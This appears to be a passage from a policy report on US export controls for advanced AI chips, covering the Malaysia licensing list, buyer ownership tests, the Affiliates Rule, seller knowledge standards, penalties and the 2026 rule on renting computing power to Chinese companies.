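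The five-country license requirement doesn't apply to chips sent to Malaysia if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company building in the Malaysian state of Johor can therefore keep receiving servers, while a Malaysian competitor there has to wait for a BIS license. The exemption protects a large part of the lawful trade and gives BIS a record of it.

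The exemption may also leave a gap. Smugglers are known to use US front companies, and a company like Janford Realtor in Tampa is headquartered in the United States, at least on paper. If it ordered servers for a data center it claimed to be building in Malaysia, the seller might only need to file a report. Under the October 2023 rule the seller would not have had to file one, so the exemption is no worse than what came before. But it makes American ownership, real or staged, more valuable to a smuggler than it was.

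Most other countries remain off the list, so shipping to Japan, Mexico or the Philippines still does not by itself trigger a license requirement. BIS added a control on data centers that serve Chinese customers. It covers every country, but whether it applies depends on what the seller knows.

### Has the trade moved?

There is no good measure yet of whether chip smugglers switch countries when BIS changes its list. The five-country requirement is only weeks old, and customs figures usually take longer to appear. The CNAS and Epoch AI estimates for the earlier lists are totals for China, so they can't show smuggling moving from one third country to another.

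The alleged order through Japan was a response to Super Micro's own block on Megaspeed, not displacement caused by the list. When Liaw allegedly asked for servers through a Japanese company, in or after February 2025, neither Malaysia nor Singapore was on the enforced list. If prosecutors are right, the episode suggests that the network already had a partner in a country that BIS considers safe, and that it could use the same kind of partner to get around the November list.

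The history since 2022 fits displacement more loosely. While the list covered only China, Chinese companies bought chips through subsidiaries in other countries. When BIS required a license for those purchases, shell buyers without visible Chinese owners placed large orders in countries that were still open. But smuggling would probably have grown in 2024 and 2025 anyway, because Chinese developers wanted more computing power and each new generation of chips was more attractive than the last.

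Researchers could eventually adapt the method that Chupilkin and colleagues used for Central Asia. They would compare server exports to the five listed countries with those to unlisted ones, before and after November 2026, using other electronics as a control. Three problems would make this difficult.

- Customs categories lump AI servers together with ordinary computers.
- Demand for AI servers is growing nearly everywhere, so a surge in the Philippines, say, might be genuine.
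- Lawful projects move as well. If a cloud company gives up on a site in Thailand and builds in Japan instead, the trade figures will look much like smugglers changing routes.

Counting missing goods avoids the last problem, because a server that reaches a real data center in Japan appears in Japan's import records and can later be found at the data center. It works less well against a smuggler who imports the chips openly and re-exports them under a different description, like the one on the shipment that Malaysian customs officers inspected in June.

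### What the November list has cost

Within a week of the rule taking effect, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of the Financial Times report. Dell and Super Micro told customers in the four countries that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. The Financial Times' sources did not know whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply.

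The halt went further, at least for a time, than the BIS rule, which required licenses but did not ban the trade. It affected honest buyers along with any smugglers among them. Critics expect sellers to withdraw from whole regions when they face a vague standard and can't tell which customers are safe. Here sellers had a bright-line rule as well, but they also faced the new data center control, a new investigation of Megaspeed and considerable political attention, and it is hard to know which of these mattered most to Nvidia.

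Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and analysts warned that the new curbs could slow the industry. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani nevertheless told operators on November 18 to comply. His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington had formally explained the requirements, and it was looking into alleged re-exports (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)).

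By December 1 Malaysia's response had become more conditional. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Taken literally, this is close to the reverse of the American position, because BIS has exempted American companies from the five-country requirement, while a Malaysian or Japanese investor needs a license. BIS can refuse that license without Malaysia's agreement, but it would find it much harder to learn what happened to a server in Johor if the Malaysian government declined to help.

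On the same day, Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips so that it could stop them from re-exporting the chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026)). Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they had no proper records of the customers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia requires its own permits for re-exporting such chips, but these do little to stop companies the government doesn't know about.

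A licensing system produces these records. Every application to BIS names a buyer, a place and a use, and sellers have to report sales to exempt American companies. The United States could share the names. If the Diffusion Rule had gone ahead, BIS would have had certificates from buyers in Malaysia since the middle of 2025.

### What a list can do that a test of the buyer can't

Sellers and customs officers can apply a country list without knowing who is behind the buyer. In the Thai server order of 2023, Tommy Shad English allegedly lied about the customer but openly named Thailand as the destination. Exports to Thailand did not need a license then, so private companies had to find out whether the customer was real. Luckily, they did when the chip's manufacturer could not verify the Thai company. Today the California hardware company would know from the delivery address that it needed a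 license, and the order would wait while BIS made its own inquiries.

The list therefore works with human judgment. The delivery address determines whether a sale needs a license, and officials then decide whether to grant it. They can compare an order with everything else they know, including the buyer's orders with other manufacturers, which no single seller can see. The results from Australian nursing homes give this arrangement some support.

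A list also covers resales after the first delivery. The 917 servers in the latest Singapore case, for example, were allegedly transferred inside the country. Such transfers now need a license if the servers contain controlled chips. If investigators find one without a license, they have found a violation, even if they never learn where the servers went. BIS could impose a civil penalty without proving that anyone intended the servers for China.

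Country lists affect cautious sellers almost immediately. For three years, Nvidia and the server makers were supposed to refuse buyers they knew were diverting chips, but judging by the alleged quantities, many chips got through. Within a week of BIS listing Malaysia, Nvidia had reportedly stopped all server shipments there. This was crude and expensive, but it meant that a smuggler in Malaysia could not have ordered a new server from Dell that week, even with the best forged papers.

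Whether the effect lasts depends on how BIS handles the applications. An application can name a false end user, as a certificate can, and Company-1 allegedly deceived auditors with a warehouse full of replicas. If BIS has too few people to check applications, it can either approve them on the paperwork alone, which lets well-prepared front companies through, or leave them waiting, which in effect bars honest Malaysian companies from buying the chips.

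Customs officers are also of limited help in enforcing the list. American officers never see a server shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, and officers in Taipei or Kuala Lumpur enforce their own countries' laws, not BIS licenses. Sellers therefore apply the list for most of the trade. Large ones such as Dell have strong reasons to obey it. A small reseller in a country off the list may be more tempted to evade it, because it only has to give its own address as the destination.

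## Do tests of the buyer and its owners stop rerouting?

Under a country list, a Malaysian university needs the same license as a front company buying for a hidden customer in Shenzhen. BIS uses four other tests to tell such buyers apart.

| Test | When a sale needs a license | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters test | The buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau | Bright line |
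| Entity List | BIS has put a party to the sale on the list | Bright line |
| Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Listed companies own at least 50% of the buyer | Bright line |
| Knowledge | The seller knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the chips will go to a forbidden user or place | Standard |

The headquarters test and the Affiliates Rule both turn on ownership, while knowledge calls for judgment.

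### Where the parent company is based

To apply the headquarters test, a seller has to follow the chain of ownership up to a company that no other company owns. Suppose a Singapore firm belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which belongs to a group in Shenzhen. A sale to the Singapore firm needs a license, although neither the delivery address nor the immediate owner is in China.

Finding out who owns a buyer is easy when its parent is a public company that names its subsidiaries in its annual report. It is much harder when the owners are private and the holding company's home country doesn't publish shareholders' names.

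BIS put the test in doubt in May 2025 when it dropped the Diffusion Rule, because it had moved the requirement for the strongest chips into that rule.

On May 31, 2026, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the test was older than the Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed. Its promise not to enforce covered only buyers without a parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau.

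BIS seems to have the stronger legal argument. The Diffusion Rule moved the requirement only for 3A090.a chips, so if that requirement had lapsed, a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia would have needed a license for a weaker 3A090.b chip but not for an H100. Nobody would have intended that result. Lawyers at the time also expected the older controls to return. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, a client note on the May 2025 announcement, described a return to the December 2024 rules, which included the headquarters test.

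Still, BIS had missed an obvious chance to prevent the confusion. In advice on diversion published on May 13, 2025, it told sellers to find out where a customer's ultimate parent was based. But it presented an unknown parent as a warning sign and did not say that a sale to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia needed a license.

*BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington on May 29, 2026, and that BIS issued its guidance that Sunday. It also cites Bloomberg's report that administration officials spent the next week arguing over whether their own policy had left a gap, and whether companies had used it to supply Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

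Two weeks later, BIS had to clear up another doubt, confirming in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement also covers servers and other products containing the chips.

There is no public count of the chips that Chinese-owned companies bought abroad during that year, and BIS did not try to recover the chips. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, genuine data center operators that may have received chips without a valid license can keep using and servicing them until BIS gives further notice, as long as they otherwise follow the rules.

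Even without that doubtful year, the test's record is mixed. The largest alleged diversions since it took effect have involved buyers with no visible Chinese parent. This could mean that the test blocked purchases through openly Chinese-owned companies, but it could also mean that determined buyers could evade it just by ordering in another company's name.

### Names on the Entity List

BIS can put a company on the Entity List wherever it is based and whoever owns it. The agency created the list in 1997 out of concern about nuclear proliferation and later widened the grounds for listing. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote if they have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it is acting against US security or foreign policy interests or is at significant risk of doing so. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote.

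The seller only has to compare the names of everyone in the transaction with the published Entity List. BIS can also list a company that has broken no American rule. For example, it warned in 2025 that it might list foreign firms that train AI models for Chinese companies if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS could therefore list a Singapore cloud company with no Chinese shareholders, even though the headquarters test does not cover it.

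One weakness of listing companies by name is that they can get new names. BIS applies a listing to the company and to any part of it that is not "legally distinct". A branch office in the same country is covered even if it trades under another name, but a separately incorporated subsidiary is not covered unless BIS lists it too. BIS complained in 2025 that it had to keep publishing rules to add affiliates, while listed companies remained free to create more.

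Listing a company can achieve little if some of its executives leave and start another. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*, which retells a New York Times investigation, says the United States cut the Chinese server and supercomputer maker Sugon off from Nvidia's chips because its customers included the Chinese military. Some of Sugon's former executives then started Nettrix, which within six months was one of China's largest makers of AI servers. Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft were doing business with it without breaking any American law.

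An ownership test might not have caught Nettrix either. Tom's Hardware describes it as a company formed by former Sugon employees, which doesn't mean Sugon owns it. Two of the warning signs BIS now publishes fit the case better. One is a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a listed company, especially if the seller used to supply that company with similar goods. The other is a new customer asking for a product that the seller designed for a customer now on the list. Both signs require the seller to know its past customers, so a big manufacturer can spot them but a reseller that opened last year can't.

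BIS has also listed some addresses where it has seen a lot of diversion, such as the offices of firms that set up and administer companies for others. These listings can expose a front company even if its name is new, at least until it rents an office elsewhere.

Listing a company has also failed when the seller had far more means to investigate customers than a server reseller does. Huawei is on the list, yet it got around TSMC's weak checks on end customers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole*.

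The Entity List now adds little to controls on AI chips going to China, because those sales already need a license. It helps against rerouting mainly by naming middlemen in other countries, and BIS has to identify them first.

### The 50% rule for affiliates

In September 2025 BIS tried to stop listed companies from using subsidiaries to avoid export restrictions. Under the Affiliates Rule, any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies faces the same restrictions as its owners. BIS borrowed the threshold from the US Treasury, which has long used it in financial sanctions, so that many sellers would already have the tools to check ownership.

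BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the text of the rule, contains an example that shows how stakes add up. Company A and Company B are both on the Entity List. A owns 35% of Company C, and B owns 15%:

35% + 15% = 50%

C is therefore covered, although neither A nor B owns close to half of it. If BIS normally refuses licenses for A but considers B's case by case, the stricter policy applies to C. C in turn owns 50% of Company D. The 50% test applies to each link in the chain separately, so D is covered as well, even though A and B together have an economic interest of only 25% in it (half of C's 50%).

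If B sells one percentage point of C to a friendly investor who isn't on the list, A and B's combined stake falls to 49% and C is no longer covered. Neither is D, because its only connection to the listed companies was through C. But A and B still collect 49% of C's profits and may have as much say over it as before.

BIS foresaw this and told sellers to treat a significant minority stake held by a listed company, or shared board members, as a warning sign that calls for more investigation. The committee can add C to the Entity List by name. BIS also asked for comments on a lower threshold. At 25%, A and B would have to sell 26 percentage points instead of one, a real loss of ownership unless the buyers were secretly holding the shares for them. The orphan subsidiaries of the 1980s, set up to be exactly half-owned, suggest that companies will arrange their ownership around whatever threshold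 a regulator picks.

The seller's duties are heavier here than under a list of names. It must work out who owns the other parties to the sale, and BIS can penalize it even for a good-faith mistake (strict liability). If a seller knows that a customer has a listed owner but can't determine the size of the stake, it must resolve the question, apply for a license or find an exception. But that requirement doesn't apply to a seller that has found no sign of a listed owner, and BIS acknowledged that in some countries ownership is opaque and reliable data is hard to get.

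The rule also hit ordinary businesses such as Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands whose Chinese majority owner, Wingtech, was under US sanctions. The month the rule came out, the Dutch government moved to take control of the company, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms* describes both sides backing down.

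Nobody knows how well the Affiliates Rule would have worked, because it lasted six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it from November 10, 2025, in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), and set it to return automatically a year later. Shortly before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

Neither notice gives a reason for the suspension, but Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) describes the first suspension as a key American concession in the trade truce between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. China's side of the truce ends on the same day as the American suspension. The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended its waivers of export controls on certain critical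 minerals to January 10. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that a two-month extension would give both sides more time for economic negotiations.

The rule was therefore suspended for its bargaining value, regardless of its effect on smuggling. BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule before suspending it. Other controls could be suspended in the same way, because any control that China dislikes has value in a negotiation. The headquarters test survived the same negotiations, but perhaps only because nobody traded it away.

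Losing the Affiliates Rule matters less for AI chips than for weaker chips and other goods, which the headquarters test doesn't cover. Under that test, a Malaysian subsidiary of a listed Chinese company already needs a license for AI chips. The Affiliates Rule would add subsidiaries of listed companies from other countries, and companies in which several listed Chinese firms hold stakes but none is the parent.

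### What the seller knew

Of the four tests, only the knowledge test can apply to a buyer whose ownership is clean and whose name and country are unlisted. Officials can infer the required awareness from a seller's conscious disregard of facts it had, according to a commentary on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog. This definition of knowledge has been in the EAR since 1996, and the United States uses the same idea against companies that pay bribes through agents and deliberately avoid asking what the agents do with the money.

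BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a guide for sellers, turns the definition into steps. A seller first looks for "red flags", meaning anything unusual that suggests an improper user, use or destination. If there are none, the seller may rely on what the customer has said and has no general duty to verify it. If there are any, the seller must ask about them and weigh the answers. A seller who is still worried must either drop the sale or give BIS the facts.

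The guide lists 29 red flags, one of them suspended together with the Affiliates Rule. Some are simple, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. One that applies directly to AI chips is an order from a distributor when the real owner or user is uncertain. Sellers also may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning where the goods are going. BIS will usually treat this as a reason for a heavier penalty. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so a company may be liable for something its compliance department never heard about.

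BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds 11 red flags written for AI chips. They include:

- a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, or far more of them afterwards;
- a home address, or no real presence online;
- a customer that won't say where its ultimate parent is based;
- a data center that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space for the servers;
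- a cloud company that can't confirm its users don't have their headquarters in China.

BIS also advises sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated, to get a written statement that the data center can run the servers, and, as best practice, to visit the data center or send an independent auditor. Sites of 10 megawatts or more, enough to power several thousand H100s, deserve extra scrutiny.

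These signs closely fit the Janford, Company-1 and Megaspeed cases. But BIS published the list in May 2025, after the Janford shipments and much of the alleged Super Micro diversion, so some of the fit comes from hindsight.

The red flags also differ a lot in how much they tell a seller. The chance that a customer showing a certain sign is a front is:

share of all customers who are fronts and show the sign ÷ share of all customers who show it

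Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a seller's 2,000 new customers are fronts. If 90% of the fronts and half of the honest customers started after October 2022, that makes 1,040 recent starters, of which 90, or about 9%, are fronts. A recent start is weak evidence because most new AI companies are honest. But if 60% of the fronts and only 3% of the honest customers can't show that they have enough electricity, 60 of the 117 customers who fail that test, or about 51%, are fronts. A seller who ships to one of them anyway has a much harder time denying awareness of a high probability that the customer is a front, though the definition gives no figure for "high".

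Some warning signs are easy to remove, since a website is cheap to set up and an old company is easy to buy. Electrical capacity is a better indicator, partly because it is expensive to fake, but it helps only if someone checks it against something other than the customer's own paperwork.

Knowledge is enough for a civil penalty, but a crime also requires willfulness. A company can therefore be fined because a salesman avoided learning where the servers went, while the salesman himself avoids prison. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors hope to prove willfulness with encrypted messages, but most sellers who avoid learning where their servers go don't leave such a record.

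### Why sellers stop at their own customer

Sellers have commercial reasons to check only their direct customers. Tom's Hardware argues that tracking products to the end user would be too expensive and might drive legitimate customers to competitors that ask fewer questions.

The knowledge standard also gives sellers a reason to stop there. A seller with no red flags may take a customer at its word, and the more it investigates, the more likely it is to find one. BIS's ban on self-blinding addresses part of this problem, but it covers information that reaches a firm in the normal course of business. A company that never investigated has a better defense than one that found signs of a problem and shipped anyway. The red flag about distributors with unknown customers encourages sellers to investigate, as does BIS's 2025 advice to ask every customer who the chips' next owner will be.

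The last test is the end-user certificate, in which the buyer declares who will use the chips and where, and promises not to pass them on. BIS recommends that the certificate also name the parent company's location and bind the customer to impose the same obligations on anyone it resells to. A refusal to sign is a useful warning, but a signature shows very little, because someone who already plans to smuggle has no reason not to lie on the form. Avellar and Grunewald think that document checks alone work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, because companies can forge papers and hide behind complicated ownership.

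The certificate is especially useful to the seller because BIS's guide lets the seller rely on it if no red flag appeared, which shifts the blame to whoever signed it. A company that collects forms mainly to protect itself has little reason to contact the supposed end user directly.

### Penalties against profits

The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each willful violation. In a civil case, BIS can demand $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar a company from trading in American goods.

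Those maximums weigh very differently on a smuggler and on an established seller. Take servers worth 100. At the resale prices Epoch AI found, a smuggler sells them for 150 to 200 and makes 50 to 100 before expenses. The largest civil penalty based on value is 200, so the fine outweighs the profit only if:

chance of paying it > 50 ÷ 200 = 25%, or up to 100 ÷ 200 = 50% at the higher price

Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of the smuggling, and many of those cases have never led to a fine. A shell company in Kuala Lumpur may have no money left to pay one. Prison is a more serious threat, but only to people within reach of American courts.

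A server builder, by contrast, might make 10 on the same sale. A penalty of 200 outweighs that profit if the chance of paying it is above 5%, and a ban on American goods would put some builders out of business. The penalties mainly frighten companies with something to lose, which is also why Nvidia and the big server makers may react so sharply when BIS adds a vague rule.

BIS has settled for much less than the maximum penalty. In April 2023 it reached a $300 million settlement with Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, over about $1.1 billion worth of drives sold to Huawei without a license. The penalty was roughly 27% of the value of the sales, while the law allowed up to 200%. BIS said the penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. A penalty of twice the profit deters a profit-maximizing company only if it expects to get caught at least half the time.

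BIS could increase the expected punishment for rerouting by asking for larger penalties or by catching more people. A higher maximum penalty has no effect on a shell company with no money. More inspections would expose the shell companies, but BIS has few staff to do them.

### Does a test of the buyer follow the buyer?

The usual argument for testing the buyer is that a country list only moves the trade to the next country, while an ownership test applies everywhere. A Chinese-owned company needs a license whether it is in Japan or the Philippines, so BIS doesn't have to guess where smugglers will go next. The test also doesn't burden a Malaysian university with no Chinese owner.

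The headquarters test is good at stopping avoidance by large, visible firms. Alibaba can't move its headquarters out of China to buy a few thousand servers, and as a public company it can't easily hide that it owns a subsidiary in Singapore. When such a company follows the rules, the test works as its supporters want in every country at once.

An ownership test does much less against a company prepared to lie or to hire a middleman, since the test depends on facts the buyer can arrange. The buyer can set up a new company, reduce a stake to 49%, or ask a partner to hold the shares. It may not even need to hide an owner, because a middleman with real Malaysian or Japanese owners can answer every ownership question truthfully and lie only about where the servers are going. Checking names and shareholdings would have done little to help Super Micro detect the alleged order for Megaspeed through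 a Japanese company, unless somebody also asked why that company suddenly wanted so many servers.

A buyer can also change its delivery address, but that means finding a partner in another country and moving heavy, expensive machines there, whereas a new company may need only a registration and a bank account. Ownership tests work better than country lists when a buyer operates across borders, but the buyer can evade them more easily by changing the company on its paperwork.

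The knowledge standard makes up for some of this because a seller can use any fact, including ones that are expensive to fake, such as whether a building has enough power. But it relies on the judgment of sellers who profit from the sale, usually see one customer at a time, and may lawfully accept a signed form if nothing looks odd.

None of the four tests can do much about a buyer that fills in every form truthfully. A Malaysian company with Malaysian owners can install every chip in its own data center, and until November 2026 it could generally then rent those chips to a developer in Beijing.

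## What happens when a Chinese company rents chips that stay abroad?

Rentals to Chinese companies were not covered by the controls until November 2026 because BIS did not regard them as exports. In January 2009, BIS answered a question about how the rules apply with an advisory opinion that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing. It reaffirmed this in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), American export controls therefore did not stop a data center from serving customers in places where shipping the same machines would have required a license.

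A customer who rents a server sends it code and data and gets results back, but the server stays where it is. BIS treated software on American servers similarly. Foreign users could run a program remotely without that counting as an export, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

For an AI developer, the trained model is the valuable part. The developer can train it on rented chips in Johor and download the weights to China. Since BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, the chips are the main thing it can regulate.

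### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

There are far fewer figures on renting than on smuggling. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access through overseas data centers could supply roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The institute published the estimate in October, before BIS announced the new rule, so it is a better guide to where the trade was heading than to what will happen now. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips was also about a third of China's computing power, at the end of 2025. If both estimates are roughly right, renting was on course to become as important to Chinese developers as smuggling was.

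Individual companies have disclosed little about these rentals. Megaspeed supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The share of its chips that served Chinese customers is not public.

On an earnings call on November 18, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" by leaving companies with less advanced computing power, no matter when they had started leasing or building abroad. It would probably also affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Executives don't often volunteer bad news like this to investors, so his comments are fairly good evidence that Tencent was relying on chips outside China. Alibaba was vaguer the next day, warning that the rule could affect some of its data center expansion abroad.

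### What section 744.24 requires

BIS did not declare that renting is an export. Instead, it added section 744.24 to the EAR, which controls deliveries of chips to data centers that will serve Chinese companies. A seller needs a license if all of the following are true:

1. The goods are advanced AI chips, products that contain them, or related software and technology. High-bandwidth memory, which has its own paragraph under 3A090, is outside this control.
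2. The goods will go into a data center, in any country.
3. The data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.
4. The seller has "knowledge" of this at the time of the sale.

Suppose a Taiwanese server builder sells 2,000 H100s to a cloud company in Osaka, which has promised to rent 1,000 of them to a developer in Shanghai. Those 1,000 chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 15.8 million. If the builder knows about the promise, it needs a license, although a sale to Japan would not otherwise require one. The main advantage of this control over a country list is that the developer can't avoid it by finding a provider in a different country.

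In Malaysia and the other four countries that BIS listed in November, most deliveries need a license whoever the customers are. American-owned providers are exempt from that requirement but still subject to Section 744.24. An American cloud company in Johor can receive servers without a license unless the servers are meant for renting 1,000 H100s to Tencent.

BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to purchases by Chinese-owned companies abroad. If the Shanghai developer's Japanese subsidiary tried to buy the 1,000 H100s, BIS would refuse by default, but it might still allow the Osaka company to rent the subsidiary the same chips. Chinese companies can therefore still get around some of the limits on buying chips by renting them, though the provider now needs BIS's approval first.

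A provider might buy chips with no plans to serve Chinese customers, then sign one up a year later. That change of use counts as an in-country transfer, so the data center's owner or operator needs its own license before its supply to Chinese companies passes the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the provider had no part in the original sale.

The change-of-use provision moves part of the enforcement work from the server seller to the cloud provider, which is better placed to do it. *美国纳管AI算力远程获取，海外数据中心出租算力将须许可*, an article on the Chinese business news site TMTPost, contrasts a chip sale, which ends once the goods ship, with a computing contract, which continues and involves the customer's identity and workloads. A provider can also cut off a tenant, whereas a server smuggled to Shenzhen can't be recalled. But the provider would lose the rent, so like any other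 seller it has a reason not to check its customers too closely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security tries to counter this by requiring data centers and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers. The checks must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in a D:5 country or Macau, which is broader than the license test. If Chinese investors own 40% of a Singapore startup whose ultimate parent is also in Singapore, the checks should reveal the stake. But renting to the startup would not count toward the threshold unless the startup was passing the computing power on to a Chinese company.

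The EAR normally exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts account for only a small share of its value. Section 744.24 has no such exemption, so a reseller can't avoid the control by arguing that the chips are a minor part of a larger foreign system.

Computing power for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, needs no license under section 744.24 because BIS doesn't think they pose the same threat. TMTPost notes that the exemption does not cover training or running generative AI models.

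The exemption spares a large and fairly harmless business, but whether it applies depends on what a tenant does with the chips. The same H100 can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. A provider that doesn't look at its tenants' work has to rely on what they say they are doing, much as a server maker relies on an end-user certificate.

**Chips in the United States.** Section 744.24 covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and BIS says it targets overseas data centers. A chip that stays in Virginia is never exported, so BIS's 2009 position still appears to apply to a Chinese company that rents it. Wiley judges that the new rule materially narrows that position without entirely overturning it.

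### How much 12 million TPP buys

The threshold is easiest to understand as a number of chips. For the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The control applies above 12 million TPP, so a data center can supply 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a license, but not 758. Chips usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the limit is 94 servers. The limit is the same for the H200. For Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP above 35,000, it is below 343 chips, or around 40 servers. Because BIS set the limit in TPP rather than in number of chips, it doesn't loosen as chips improve.

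TMTPost points out that developers of leading models often need tens of thousands of chips. A training run that takes three months on 20,000 H100s would take more than six years on 757, even if the work divided perfectly. The threshold blocks frontier training at any one data center, but a Chinese company can still rent enough chips to train smaller models, adapt existing ones or serve a fair number of users. BIS said it wanted to prevent both the training and running of advanced models, but the threshold does much less to prevent running them.

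### Splitting a contract

A threshold gives customers a reason to split their orders. Suppose the developer in Shanghai wants 1,500 H100s, or about 23.7 million TPP. It could sign two contracts for 750 chips, and each would come to just under 11.9 million TPP.

If one provider splits the chips evenly between two sites, the text applies only if the sites are "linked". Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. BIS adds up the computing power across linked sites, so the provider would need a license.

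This definition suits training fairly well, because chips training one model together must constantly exchange data, and sites that do so are likely to count as linked. But when a developer runs a finished model, each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users, so the developer loses little by keeping the sites unlinked. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An honest operator following that advice might look much the same from outside as one helping a customer stay under the threshold.

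A customer can generally escape the control by splitting the contract between two providers, say in Osaka and Sydney. The two providers' sites might count together if they worked as one system, because the definition of linked sites depends on how they are connected. Otherwise each provider is below the threshold and may not know that the other exists. Only the customer is sure to know the total, but the suppliers are responsible for getting a license. Splitting is cumbersome for the biggest users, since renting 100,000 H100s this way would take at least 133 separate data centers. It would be much easier for a company that needs a few thousand chips to serve its users.

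The developer could also use two customers with no visible common owner, such as two Singapore startups that each rent 750 chips at the same site and hand over the logins. The text does apply here, because it covers "direct or indirect access" and computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. The startups' ownership doesn't matter if they are renting on the developer's behalf. But a license is required only if the supplier has "knowledge", and a provider that checks only shareholdings would find nothing wrong. It would have to notice other signs, such as both startups paying from the same bank account. Audits of cloud providers might find such signs, if someone carries them out.

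When several genuine, openly Chinese customers use one data center, it is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". Morrison Foerster's summary uses the plural and Wiley's the singular. If the threshold applies to each customer, ten unrelated Chinese firms could each rent 750 H100s from the same provider. If it applies to all of them together, renting 750 to the first firm would leave the provider eight chips short of the limit. The joint reading seems more likely, since BIS measures an "aggregate" at the data center.

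### Data centers that already have Chinese customers

A provider that was already above the threshold when BIS published the rule has 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". This wording reflects a practical limit. The chips are already in Osaka or Johor, so BIS's most direct hold over a foreign provider is its ability to block future deliveries. That threat is strong against a company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker against one content to run its H100s until they wear out.

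Lawyers disagree with BIS about whether some existing arrangements were lawful. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely as "significant but contestable".

The providers' best defense is the 2009 opinion, which BIS had reaffirmed and not withdrawn. BIS also calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, and it would hardly need to extend them if they already covered rentals.

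But the older license requirement, as BIS describes it, covers chips "for" companies with a Chinese parent. That could mean only chips that such a company buys, which fits the 2009 opinion, or it could also include chips that a provider buys to serve it. On the second reading, a provider that filled a hall with H100s under a long contract with one Chinese tenant might have needed a license all along. The argument that a license was needed is weaker for a provider with many customers, since its chips were not clearly for any one of them.

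BIS's May 2026 guidance had already made some providers uneasy. It let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using chips they already had, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS did not define the term. BIS also referred companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* interprets this as a possible sign of more enforcement. A provider with a large Chinese tenant may now hesitate to apply for a license, because applying would reveal an arrangement that BIS might consider unlawful.

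### Who pays for the checks

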